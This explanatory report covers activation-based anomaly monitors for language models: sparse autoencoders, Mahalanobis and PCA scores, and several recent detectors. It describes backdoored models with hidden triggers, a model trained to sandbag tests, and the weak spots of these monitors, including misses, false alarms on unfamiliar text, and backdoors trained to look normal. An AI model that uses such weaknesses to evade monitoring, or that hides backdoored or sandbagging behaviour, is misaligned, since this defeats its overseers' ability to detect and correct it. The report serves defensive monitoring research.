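# Explaining anomaly alarms from a model's internal activations

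## What does it mean to explain why a model's internal activity is unusual?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the text that should follow, piece by piece. To do this, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. An activation monitor is a separate, usually small program that reads these values while the model runs. Some monitors look for one known kind of misuse. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn from trusted examples what normal activations look like and raise an alarm when a new case differs too much from them. Explaining such an alarm means identifying the internal variables that made the case unusual, so that whoever receives the alarm has a place to start investigating.

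Demand for such explanations has grown because a model's written output is becoming a less dependable guide to what the model is doing. Lindsey (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that one of the company's newest models is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on building monitors that inspect activations directly and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it has happened. An alarm without an explanation is useful for monitoring but does very little to help identify those causes.

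### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the list at any layer as carrying everything the model has computed about that token so far. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) study some models whose list has about 4,096 entries.

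A single entry rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. The usual account is that a network represents a concept as a direction, which is a particular weighted mixture of all the entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) adopts this as a working hypothesis. On this account, a network fits in more concepts than it has entries by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A feature is a direction that stands for one property of the input or of the model's state.

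To find these directions researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both the squared error between x and the sum and the total strength of the active features. The penalty on strength pushes most fᵢ to exactly zero.

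Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, yet in all three the average token activated fewer than 300. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Someone explaining an alarm could therefore examine a few hundred active features, some with readable labels, instead of thousands of activation entries that mean nothing individually. The summed features accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, but as much as 35 per cent may lie outside every feature, and no feature would describe an anomaly there.

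Neurons, the individual computing units inside a layer, fell out of favour as units of explanation because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reconsidered neurons by looking at what each one adds to the residual stream. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A detector can thus read several kinds of coordinate, including neurons, SAE features and plant sensors, and this report calls any of them a *variable*.

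### Reference sets, scores and thresholds

An anomaly detector starts from a reference set, the trusted examples that define what is normal. For example, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The reference set held only easy questions with names from the correct-answer group. The test questions were hard and used names from both groups, none of which appeared in the reference set. The detector therefore had no examples of the faulty behaviour to learn from. It used a description of the trusted activations to give each new activation an anomaly score, a single number that grows with distance from that description.

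An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal cases. The fraction of normal cases that set off an alarm is the false-positive rate. A service with a million normal requests a day and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent produces 10,000 false alarms daily, which is one reason an operator would want each alarm to indicate what to check.

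Researchers usually compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds operators mostly care about, which are those that few normal cases pass. One standard detector that Chen and colleagues ran on the model LLaMA3-8B had an AUROC of 0.913 but caught only 41 per cent of unsafe cases at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

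A supervised probe learns from labelled examples of the harm itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran prompts labelled as cyber attacks or harmless through Google's Gemini model, recorded the activations at a middle layer, and trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest version multiplies each token's activation by a learned list of weights and averages the results over the prompt. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. When such a probe fires, nobody needs to work out what kind of thing it found, because the training labels already defined it. The label is coarse, though. Attack prompts closely resemble legitimate requests for help with defensive security, and a probe that wrongly fires on one of those requests labels it a cyber attack too.

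A supervised probe requires someone to have foreseen the harm and collected examples of it. Chen and colleagues' detectors do without those examples, and on models of 8 billion parameters or more their AUROC was roughly 0.04 to 0.08 lower than a supervised probe's. The researchers also warn that harmless inputs may score high if they come from a domain the reference set barely covers. An anomaly alarm therefore doesn't identify its cause, which may just be an unfamiliar subject. Any explanation has to come from a further calculation.

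### A distance that allows for correlation

Much of that calculation turns on how the detector measures distance. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Johnston and colleagues computed layer by layer. From the reference set the detector estimates a mean μ for every variable and a covariance matrix Σ, a table that holds each variable's variance and records how strongly each pair of variables moves together. The squared distance of a new activation x is

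D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With one variable, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several uncorrelated variables, it is the sum of those squares. When the variables are correlated, it also depends on whether their deviations fit the usual correlations between them.

Take two features, A and B, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9, so that in trusted examples they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula becomes

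D² = (A² − 1.8AB + B²) / 0.19

At the point (2, 2), both features are two standard deviations above their means, and D² = 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2. At (2, 0), feature A is just as high but feature B is at its mean, and D² = 4/0.19, or about 21.1. The Mahalanobis distance is larger for (2, 0) because the two features normally rise together, and here A is high without B. In straight-line distance, (2, 2) is farther from the centre, at 2.8 units against 2.0. If the trusted cases follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 12 per cent of them have a larger D² than (2, 2), and only about one in 37,000 has a larger D² than (2, 0). A threshold that lets through 99 per cent of normal cases falls at D² = 9.2, so (2, 0) would raise an alarm and (2, 2) would not.

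It is unclear which feature the alarm should name. A is the only one away from its mean, but it is only two standard deviations high, which happens fairly often. When A is at 2, the reference set predicts B at about 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so B is more than four standard deviations below its predicted value. Something may have pushed A up by itself, or both features may have risen together as usual before something suppressed B. The score is 21.1 in either case, so it can't be used to tell which happened. Engineers have devised several formulas for dividing a score among its variables, but the formulas can disagree. They are also prone to smearing, in which part of a faulty variable's effect is attributed to normal variables.

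Two features have only one correlation between them, but a covariance matrix over 4,096 variables has more than 8 million distinct entries, and all of them can affect a single anomaly score.

### Detection, isolation and diagnosis

Chemical engineers faced this problem decades before anyone monitored a language model. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues) notes that a modern plant records hundreds of variables, most of them heavily correlated because the same process drives them all. Charts that track one sensor at a time miss a case like (2, 0). In the early 1990s, engineers began using methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated measurements with a few uncorrelated combinations. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) reports that these methods produce monitoring charts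 that work reliably on correlated data, but that finding the source of a fault is considerably harder than detecting it.

The chart condenses all the sensors into one or two statistics, and when one crosses its limit, it doesn't show the root cause. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues point out that a classifier could identify the cause if the plant had enough records of every past fault. Plants seldom do, because their designers and operators work to keep them running normally. An AI company with plenty of ordinary traffic but few examples of the misbehaviour it fears has much the same problem.

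Process engineers separate three tasks: detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation finds the variables involved, and diagnosis finds the cause. Usage varies. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines isolation as finding a fault's kind, location and time of detection, and treats it as part of diagnosis. A list of suspicious sensors doesn't meet even that definition of isolation, because it gives only a rough location and not the kind of fault.

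*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests language models as supervisors of a simulated plant. The simulation can reproduce several reactor faults, including a vent that has lost capacity, a pressure sensor with a constant error and a heater stuck at high output. An engineer who learns only that the pressure reading set off the alarm has isolated a variable but has not diagnosed the fault. The reactor could be dangerous, or it could be healthy with a bad gauge. Vyas and Mercangöz still use PCA to monitor the plant and leave diagnosis to a separate step. They observe that even a correct diagnosis does not by itself determine what the operator should do.

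In a language model, detection means that the score passed the threshold. Isolation might yield a handful of SAE features. A diagnosis would be, for example, "the prompt contains a backdoor trigger". A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The same features could also fit a different diagnosis, such as that the user pasted in a type of document that was missing from the reference set.

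### Unusual activity and unusual reasons

The proposal to flag unusual mechanisms inside a model came from Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model usually predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will be there, but it might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Christiano proposes explaining how the model arrives at its prediction on a trusted set of cases without tampering, then testing whether that explanation holds on a new input.

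An anomaly here is an unusual way of processing an input. The model may process an odd input routinely and an innocuous one strangely. Christiano frames the test as an attribution problem, asking how much of the output's departure from its average the normal reasons account for. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for this purpose, and in practice most detectors instead measure how far the activations lie from trusted ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe a detector that only has to notice that an unusual mechanism is active before interpretability methods are used to examine it. This is far more tractable than fully explaining the model, but it doesn't isolate or diagnose the mechanism.

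That person may want to know which features make this input's score high. This is a question about the detector, and the answer depends on the reference set and the scoring formula. Or they may want to know which features caused the behaviour. This is a question about the model, and answering it requires changing something inside the model and observing the output. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does this by subtracting the contributions of chosen SAE features from the residual stream at every token, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged.

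The features that raise an anomaly score can be entirely different from those that cause the behaviour of concern. Suppose a company builds its reference set from English conversations, and a user writing in Portuguese persuades the model to reveal confidential data. Features for Portuguese may account for most of the score but play no part in the leak. The features that cause the leak may be active at ordinary strengths and add almost nothing to the score. In cases like (2, 0), a feature can also raise the score by being inactive when the reference set predicts it will be active. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing in the model, so a removal test can't show whether its absence affects the behaviour. Testing that requires restoring the feature and checking whether the behaviour changes.

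## How do monitors flag unusual activations, and how reliable are they?

Some anomaly scores are sums with one term for each variable, so each term is that variable's contribution. Others mix the variables together, and finding each one's contribution takes a further calculation. In the experiments so far, both kinds detect anomalies about equally well. The bigger problem is reliability, because detectors that do well on one model or task often fail on another, and harmless text can set them off just by being unfamiliar.

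### Which scores divide among their variables?

The full Mahalanobis distance is hard to divide among individual features because its square contains a term for each pair of correlated features as well as one for each feature. The earlier features A and B, for example, have a correlation of 0.9. At the point (2, 2), A and B contribute 21.1 each, and their shared term contributes −37.9, which brings the total down to 4.2. The shared term is far larger in magnitude than the total, and it belongs to both features.

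The diagonal Mahalanobis distance leaves out the pairs by treating every variable as independent of the rest:

D²(diagonal) = (x₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (x₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + … + (xₙ − μₙ)²/σₙ²

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of variable i in the reference set. The attribution is immediate, but the detector misses broken correlations. Like straight-line distance, it ranks (2, 2) above (2, 0). It also assigns the whole score at (2, 0) to A, even if the anomaly arose because something suppressed B.

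Another score works only with SAE features. It counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active in the reference set, so the attribution is the list of those features. This is probably the easiest alarm to interpret. However, the count doesn't change when a familiar feature fires at ten times its usual strength or when an expected feature is inactive.

A reference set that mixes computer code, arithmetic and conversation has no single typical activation, so some detectors sort the reference examples into clusters and measure how far a new case lies from the nearest cluster's centre. If the distance is a sum of absolute or squared differences, each variable's contribution is exactly its own term in the sum. These contributions depend on which centre is nearest, so a small change in a case near the border between two clusters can change them greatly.

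The local outlier factor compares how closely the nearest reference examples surround a new case with how closely other reference examples surround those neighbours. The score is the density around the neighbours divided by the density around the new case, so it is near 1 for a case within a cluster and well above 1 for an isolated one. The detector can list the nearest reference examples, but the score doesn't show how much each variable contributed.

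Two newer methods produce scores that can be broken down by example or by layer instead of by feature. The first compares the case with trusted examples one at a time, which gives a score for each example. The second compares the model with a second model and gives a score for each layer.

### Near-perfect on arithmetic, close to guessing elsewhere

Johnston and colleagues tested several of these scores on the models they had trained to apply a faulty rule to one group of names. The models were copies of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects. The models were trained to answer correctly for 16 "Alice-like" names and to apply the faulty rule for 16 "Bob-like" names. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe the faulty rule for addition as adding one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 gives 36 instead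 of 26.

The reference set used four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test set used twelve other names from each group and the hardest quarter. A good detector had to classify harder questions and new Alice-like names as normal and still flag prompts with Bob-like names.

Using a variety of names corrected a flaw in earlier work at EleutherAI, the research group behind the study. In a research update before the paper, EleutherAI reported that a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 when the only names were Alice and Bob. It could have reached that score just by detecting that "Alice" was missing from the prompt. An explanation of such an alarm would correctly identify the name as the cause but reveal nothing about the faulty rule. With more names, detection became harder on many of the datasets.

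The table gives mean AUROCs from the harder version. A dash means that the study reports no result for that combination.

| What the detector reads | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Full Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| SAE features | Diagonal Mahalanobis | – | 0.729 |
| SAE features | Count of unseen features | – | 0.737 |
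| Estimated effects on the answer | Full Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Estimated effects on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The last two rows use estimated effects instead of activations. For each attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. Looking for unusual effects is closer to Christiano's idea of an anomaly as an unusual reason for an output. Detectors that used these effects were less accurate on Llama, but they sometimes worked where detectors that used activations failed. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 on estimated effects and 0.513 on activations.

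The scores behind these averages differ sharply by task. On Llama, the full Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on all five arithmetic datasets and between 0.37 and 0.54 on the other five. The mean of 0.741 includes three datasets on which Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was nothing for a detector to find. Without those three, the mean rises to about 0.86. But the detector also scored only 0.49 on city populations and 0.54 on sentiment, even though Llama did learn the faulty rules for both.

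A task that is easy on one model can be hard on another. Averaged over all the detectors, the AUROC for city populations was 0.91 on Mistral and 0.49 on Llama. No detector worked across every model and task. Giving the detectors unlabelled test cases as well as the reference set helped somewhat. The best detector of this type averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but an operator must first collect a batch of suspect traffic, so it can't catch an anomaly the first time it happens.

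Johnston and colleagues found a ratio that predicted the detectors' success fairly well: the squared distance between the average Alice-like activation and the average Bob-like activation, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. These detectors seem to need the two ways of answering to differ substantially in the activations as a whole. A small difference can change the answer without changing the anomaly score much. After weak results on Llama, EleutherAI concluded in a second update that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect, and it paused the work.

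Performance depended more on the task than on which anomaly score was used. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the full Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the SAE feature count and 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor. Johnston and colleagues suggest that detectors based on activations mostly draw the same distinctions. That may be right, but the correlations only show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers, not that they flag the same inputs or that their alarms would be attributed to the same variables.

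### FREQMASK-KM, step by step

Chen and colleagues designed a detector whose score is a sum over SAE features. They call it FREQMASK-KM, after its two main ingredients, a frequency mask and a clustering method called k-means. It works as follows:

1. Run each safe example through the model and let the model write its response. Record the residual stream at the last token of the response, at one layer in the middle or later part of the model.
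2. Convert each recording into the strengths of 16,384 SAE features.
3. Sort the examples into clusters with k-means, which looks for centres that keep the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre small. The researchers used between 50 and 200 clusters, depending on the model.
4. Count how often each feature is active across the whole safe set and keep only the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 of them. This list is the mask.
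5. For a new case, compute the SAE features and find the nearest cluster centre, using all the features.
6. Add up the absolute differences between the case and that centre over the features in the mask, and raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

In symbols, the score is

s(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, summed over the features j in the mask

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the new case and μⱼ is its average strength in the nearest cluster. Each term is one feature's contribution. The formula doesn't divide by a feature's usual spread, however, so a feature that varies widely in normal traffic can make a large contribution without being unusual.

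FREQMASK-KM's mask includes only the features that were most often active in the reference set, so it leaves out any that were never active there. Those are exactly the features that Johnston and colleagues' count detector relies on. The two detectors could therefore flag the same case but list entirely different features.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on six models. Their safe set held about 206,000 responses to maths problems, coding tasks, exam questions and general instructions, along with the harmless portions of three safety benchmarks. They kept a fifth of the safe set for testing. The unsafe cases were requests for harmful content, hateful text, and attacks meant to get past a model's refusals. The detection rate in the table is the share of unsafe cases caught at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

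| Model | AUROC: FREQMASK-KM | AUROC: full Mahalanobis | AUROC: supervised probe | Detection: FREQMASK-KM | Detection: full Mahalanobis | Detection: supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 | 29% | 26% | 88% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 | 68% | 46% | 96% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 | 46% | 41% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 | 43% | 46% | 96% |
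| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 | 54% | 42% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 | 26% | 64% | 94% |

The supervised probe outperforms FREQMASK-KM throughout, and the gap is much wider in detection rates than in AUROC. On LLaMA3 8B, the AUROCs differ by only 0.035, but the probe catches about twice as many unsafe cases. FREQMASK-KM clearly outperforms the full Mahalanobis distance on Ministral and GPT-oss but falls far behind it on Gemma.

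The detector fits its clusters and mask without any unsafe examples. But the researchers chose the number of clusters and the size of the mask by comparing AUROCs, which requires labelled unsafe cases. An operator without such cases would have to guess these settings, and a bad guess could make the detector much worse. On Ministral, the AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.768 with 100.

A second detector in the study, LEARNEDMASK-LORA, learns a separate mask for each cluster and, on most of the models, also makes small adjustments to the SAE. It scores a case by how badly the adjusted SAE reconstructs the activation. It did much better on Gemma, with a detection rate of 64 per cent. However, its score can't be split into contributions from individual features, because the reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the chosen features fail to describe.

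### Do SAE features make detection better?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether SAE features improve detection. Johnston and colleagues found that SAE features did slightly worse than plain activations on Llama, scoring 0.729 and 0.737 against 0.741. Chen and colleagues report a large gain, which they break down by comparing detectors on the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

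The starting point is CVDD, a detector that trains a small network to transform the activations and then measures their distance to the nearest of several centres. Its mean AUROC was 0.692. Replacing the small network with an SAE raised this to 0.806. FREQMASK-KM, which adds the mask and uses absolute differences, reached 0.904.

The mask accounts for only part of that last gain. Without it, FREQMASK-KM still averaged an AUROC of 0.860 when the researchers reselected the best number of clusters for each model. Nearly all of the mask's benefit was on GPT-oss and Gemma, where it raised the AUROC by 0.119 and 0.090. On the other models it changed the AUROC by 0.014 or less.

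Chen and colleagues argue that detection is feasible because similar inputs share a small set of active features, which varies between neighbourhoods. If so, a separate mask for each cluster should help. But when they picked the most frequent features within each cluster, the mean AUROC fell to 0.790. LEARNEDMASK-LORA, which also uses separate masks, averaged 0.909, so local masks can work, but a feature's frequency within its cluster doesn't seem to be a good basis for choosing them.

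Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different baselines. CVDD was a weak detector on plain activations. On the same activations, the full Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.893, and a Gaussian mixture, which describes the reference set as several overlapping bell curves, averaged 0.903. FREQMASK-KM's 0.904 is barely higher. Both studies are consistent with the view that SAE features improve simple distance measures but add little to a method that already models the spread of the activations well.

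Other differences in the set-up may matter. Chen and colleagues trained each SAE on safe responses from the model they were monitoring, whereas Johnston and colleagues used SAEs trained on the original Llama, before it learned the faulty rules. The anomalies were also very different. Harmful requests and hateful text differ from maths problems in subject and tone, while the Alice-like and Bob-like prompts differ only in the name and the rule that goes with it.

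The two studies also use feature strengths differently. Within each cluster, Chen and colleagues listed the features active in most safe cases and those active in most unsafe cases. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list, and the median result was at least 0.94 on every model. Unsafe cases mostly activated the same features as safe cases but at different strengths, which a count of unseen features can't detect. The comparison covered only features in the mask, which are common by design, so it doesn't show whether rarer features also distinguish the unsafe cases.

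A tie in accuracy is good enough for someone who has to explain alarms, because with SAE features the score is built from variables that a person may be able to interpret. Nothing in these results suggests that using these features makes detection much worse.

### When harmless text is merely unfamiliar

In the experiments described so far, Chen and colleagues took their harmless test cases from the same sources as the reference set. Live traffic can include text from other sources, so they added about 54,000 harmless examples from two sources not represented in the reference set: everyday sentence-completion problems and ordinary requests for help. They kept the threshold that flags 5 per cent of familiar safe text. At that threshold, FREQMASK-KM flagged between 12 per cent (GPT-oss) and 92 per cent (Qwen2 1.5B) of the unfamiliar examples.

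The AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so a random harmless case was more likely than not to score higher than a random unsafe one.

Unfamiliar text explains only part of the fall in AUROC. The earlier figures were averages over three categories of unsafe case, whereas this test pooled all the unsafe cases. The detection rate on LLaMA3 was also lower, at 14 per cent compared with 46 per cent in the earlier test, even though adding harmless text can't change how many unsafe cases pass a threshold set on familiar text. The false-positive rates are therefore better evidence of the effect of unfamiliar text, and they are high enough to be a concern.

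Johnston and colleagues ran into a similar problem by accident. In their science questions, more than 99 per cent of the easy items had the answer "true" and more than 99 per cent of the hard ones had the answer "false", so normal test cases were very unlike the reference set even before any faulty rule applied. Mistral had learned the faulty rule for these questions, but the detectors averaged an AUROC of only 0.52. The researchers think the shift in answers may have contributed to the low score.

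Chen and colleagues repaired most of the damage with a small amount of labelled data. They noticed that unsafe cases and unfamiliar harmless cases landed in different clusters. On each model, between two and nine clusters held half of all the unsafe cases, and between one and three other clusters held half of the unfamiliar harmless ones. So they adjusted the score separately in each cluster:

g(x) = a × s(x) + b

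Each cluster has its own a and b. The researchers fitted them on 1 per cent each of the unsafe cases and the unfamiliar harmless cases, plus half of the familiar safe test cases. For clusters with few labelled cases, the values stayed close to a single pair fitted to all the data. With this adjustment, FREQMASK-KM flagged at most 4.1 per cent of the unfamiliar harmless text, and its AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99.

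This recovery is impressive, but the detector now needs examples of harm. One per cent of the unsafe cases is roughly 3,100 labelled examples, though even about ten of each kind helped, raising the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89. The harmless text in the final test also came from the same two sources as that used for the adjustment. The experiment shows that a detector can learn to accept a new kind of harmless text once someone has labelled some of it, but the next unfamiliar kind could again set off many false alarms.

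The adjustment also makes an alarm harder to explain. Because b belongs to the cluster as a whole, part of the score now depends on which cluster the case falls in and can't be assigned to any feature. Every model also had clusters in which unsafe cases lay closer to the centre than safe ones. The procedure can set a to a negative value there, so that an unusually small distance counts as evidence of harm. In such a cluster, a list of the features farthest from the centre would show the ones that lowered the score.

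### Asking whether trusted examples account for a case

Whoever controls a model's training can teach it to misbehave while its activations still look normal to a detector. Partly for this reason, Lyons Keenan and colleagues make small changes to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and observe how its behaviour on different inputs changes. Their method doesn't use activations for its score.

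The procedure changes the model's weights in about 1,000 small, partly random steps, while a restoring term keeps them close to their trained values. After each step, the detector computes the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss measures how improbable the original model's answer is under the altered model, so the method needs no correct answers for new inputs. Each input then has a series of losses, one per step. The detector computes the correlation between the new input's series and each trusted example's series, and raises an alarm if the average correlation is low.

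The intuition, according to Lyons Keenan and colleagues, is that inputs that depend on the same internal mechanism move together when the weights change, while inputs that depend on different mechanisms drift apart. They also give a mathematical reason to expect inputs that trigger a backdoor to drift apart from normal ones. A backdoor that spoiled the model's normal answers would soon be noticed, so a hidden one should depend mainly on combinations of weights that normal answers hardly use. They confirmed this pattern in a small image model but say it still needs checking in larger ones.

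On language models with backdoors, the new method does much better than detectors that read activations. In one test, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 answered normally unless the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer, in which case it replied with a fixed hostile phrase. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the full Mahalanobis distance. The gap was smaller for a simple fixed trigger that the model had learned thoroughly, where the new method had 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.943. These tests counted only cases in which the model behaved as its training intended.

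The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on an arithmetic model of the kind that EleutherAI built. That test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' version because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. It also used a variant of the method that examines all the test cases together. Much simpler detectors had already scored almost perfectly on arithmetic, so this result doesn't show whether the method would succeed on sentiment or city populations.

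Because the score is an average over trusted examples, it can be split exactly into a contribution from each one. For a normal input, these contributions may be informative because they show which trusted examples the model handles similarly. They are much less informative for an alarm, which occurs when the correlations with all the trusted examples are low. The operator learns that the trusted examples don't account for the input, but not which feature is responsible.

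An operator could compare flagged cases with one another to tell whether two alarms have the same origin, though not what the origin is. In a model with two backdoors, the flagged cases formed two separate groups, both apart from the normal cases.

Harmless novelty is a problem for this method too. With a slightly different loss, the method distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images with AUROCs between about 0.80 and 0.90. The researchers present this as a useful ability, and for some purposes it is, but it also means an input can raise the score just by being new.

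The calculation is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input for the Gemma model and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first, with a low threshold, and using theirs only on the inputs it flags.

### Comparing a model with a trained double

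A reference set describes normal activations through a mean, a set of clusters or a list of neighbours. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) replace that description with a second model. They take a publicly available model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream, layer by layer, on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger.

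To score a new prompt, the detector runs both models and compares the directions of their residual streams at the prompt's last token:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θₗ), summed over the layers l

Here θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l. The sum is close to zero when the models agree everywhere.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect, and an AI model had written most of these to cover ordinary subjects. One suspect produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above the harmless average. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above it, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7.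 An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore find related prompts at the top of the list and work out what they had in common.

Across eight models with backdoors, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking relevant groups near the top. Random orderings averaged between about 0.17 and 0.31. The method scored 0.87 on a model trained to underperform in multiple-choice tests. It did much worse on political censorship in two released Chinese models. For DeepSeek, it scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random ordering.

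Some of this success depends on the test set. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but an arbitrary password has no related subjects that could lead an auditor to it.

The 518 groups covered a wide range of harmless subjects, and for the Harry Potter model most of their scores fell within a narrow band. This suggests that an ordinary change of subject affects the method less than it does FREQMASK-KM. But harmless differences between the two models can still raise the score. If the clean model and the suspect model learned to refuse harmful requests in different ways, they will diverge on sensitive prompts even when nobody has tampered with either.

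The method suits an auditor examining a finished model better than an operator watching live traffic, because each new suspect model requires its own training run. It mainly outputs a ranking of prompts. Each prompt's score divides exactly among the layers, so an auditor can see where in the network the two models diverge, but not which features they differ on.

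## How can an anomaly score be divided among the variables behind it?

A Mahalanobis distance contains terms that involve pairs of variables, so dividing the distance among individual variables requires a rule for sharing those terms. Process engineers devised three standard rules for monitoring charts based on principal component analysis (PCA), but the rules work for any score with the same algebraic form, including those from the Mahalanobis detectors that Johnston and colleagues ran on language models. At the point (2, 0), where feature A is high and feature B is at its mean, each of the three rules divides the score differently.

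### The model plane and the residual space

In PCA, the first component is the direction along which the reference set varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. The operator keeps the leading components, which span what engineers call the model plane, although it usually has more than two dimensions. The discarded components span the residual space. Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022), in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, monitored 18 sensors on a light aircraft and kept 14 components, the smallest number that explained at least 98 per cent of the variance.

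The same method works on activations. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) takes the residual stream at the last token of each safe prompt, computes the leading component at each layer, and scores a new prompt by how far the direction of its activations is from that component.

From here on, x stands for a case's deviations from the reference means, each divided by that variable's standard deviation. PCA splits x into two parts: x̂, the nearest point on the model plane, and the residual x̃, which is what remains. The squared prediction error (SPE), also called Q, is the squared length of the residual:

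SPE = x̃₁² + x̃₂² + … + x̃ₙ²

It is large when a case breaks the usual correlations. Hotelling's T² measures how far the case lies from the centre within the plane:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tᵣ²/λᵣ

Here tₖ is the case's coordinate along component k, λₖ is that component's variance in the reference set, and r is the number of components kept. T² is large when the variables move together as usual but by much more than usual.

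For features A and B, whose correlation is 0.9, the first component is the direction in which both rise together, with variance 1.9. The second is the direction in which they diverge, with variance 0.1. If the operator keeps only the first component, the point (2, 2) lies on the plane, with an SPE of 0 and a T² of 4.2. The point (2, 0) has a residual of (1, −1), which gives an SPE of 2 and a T² of only 1.1. If the reference set follows a bell curve, 99 per cent of normal cases have an SPE below about 0.66, and 99 per cent have a T² below about 6.6. With these values as the limits, (2, 0) raises an alarm on the SPE chart alone.

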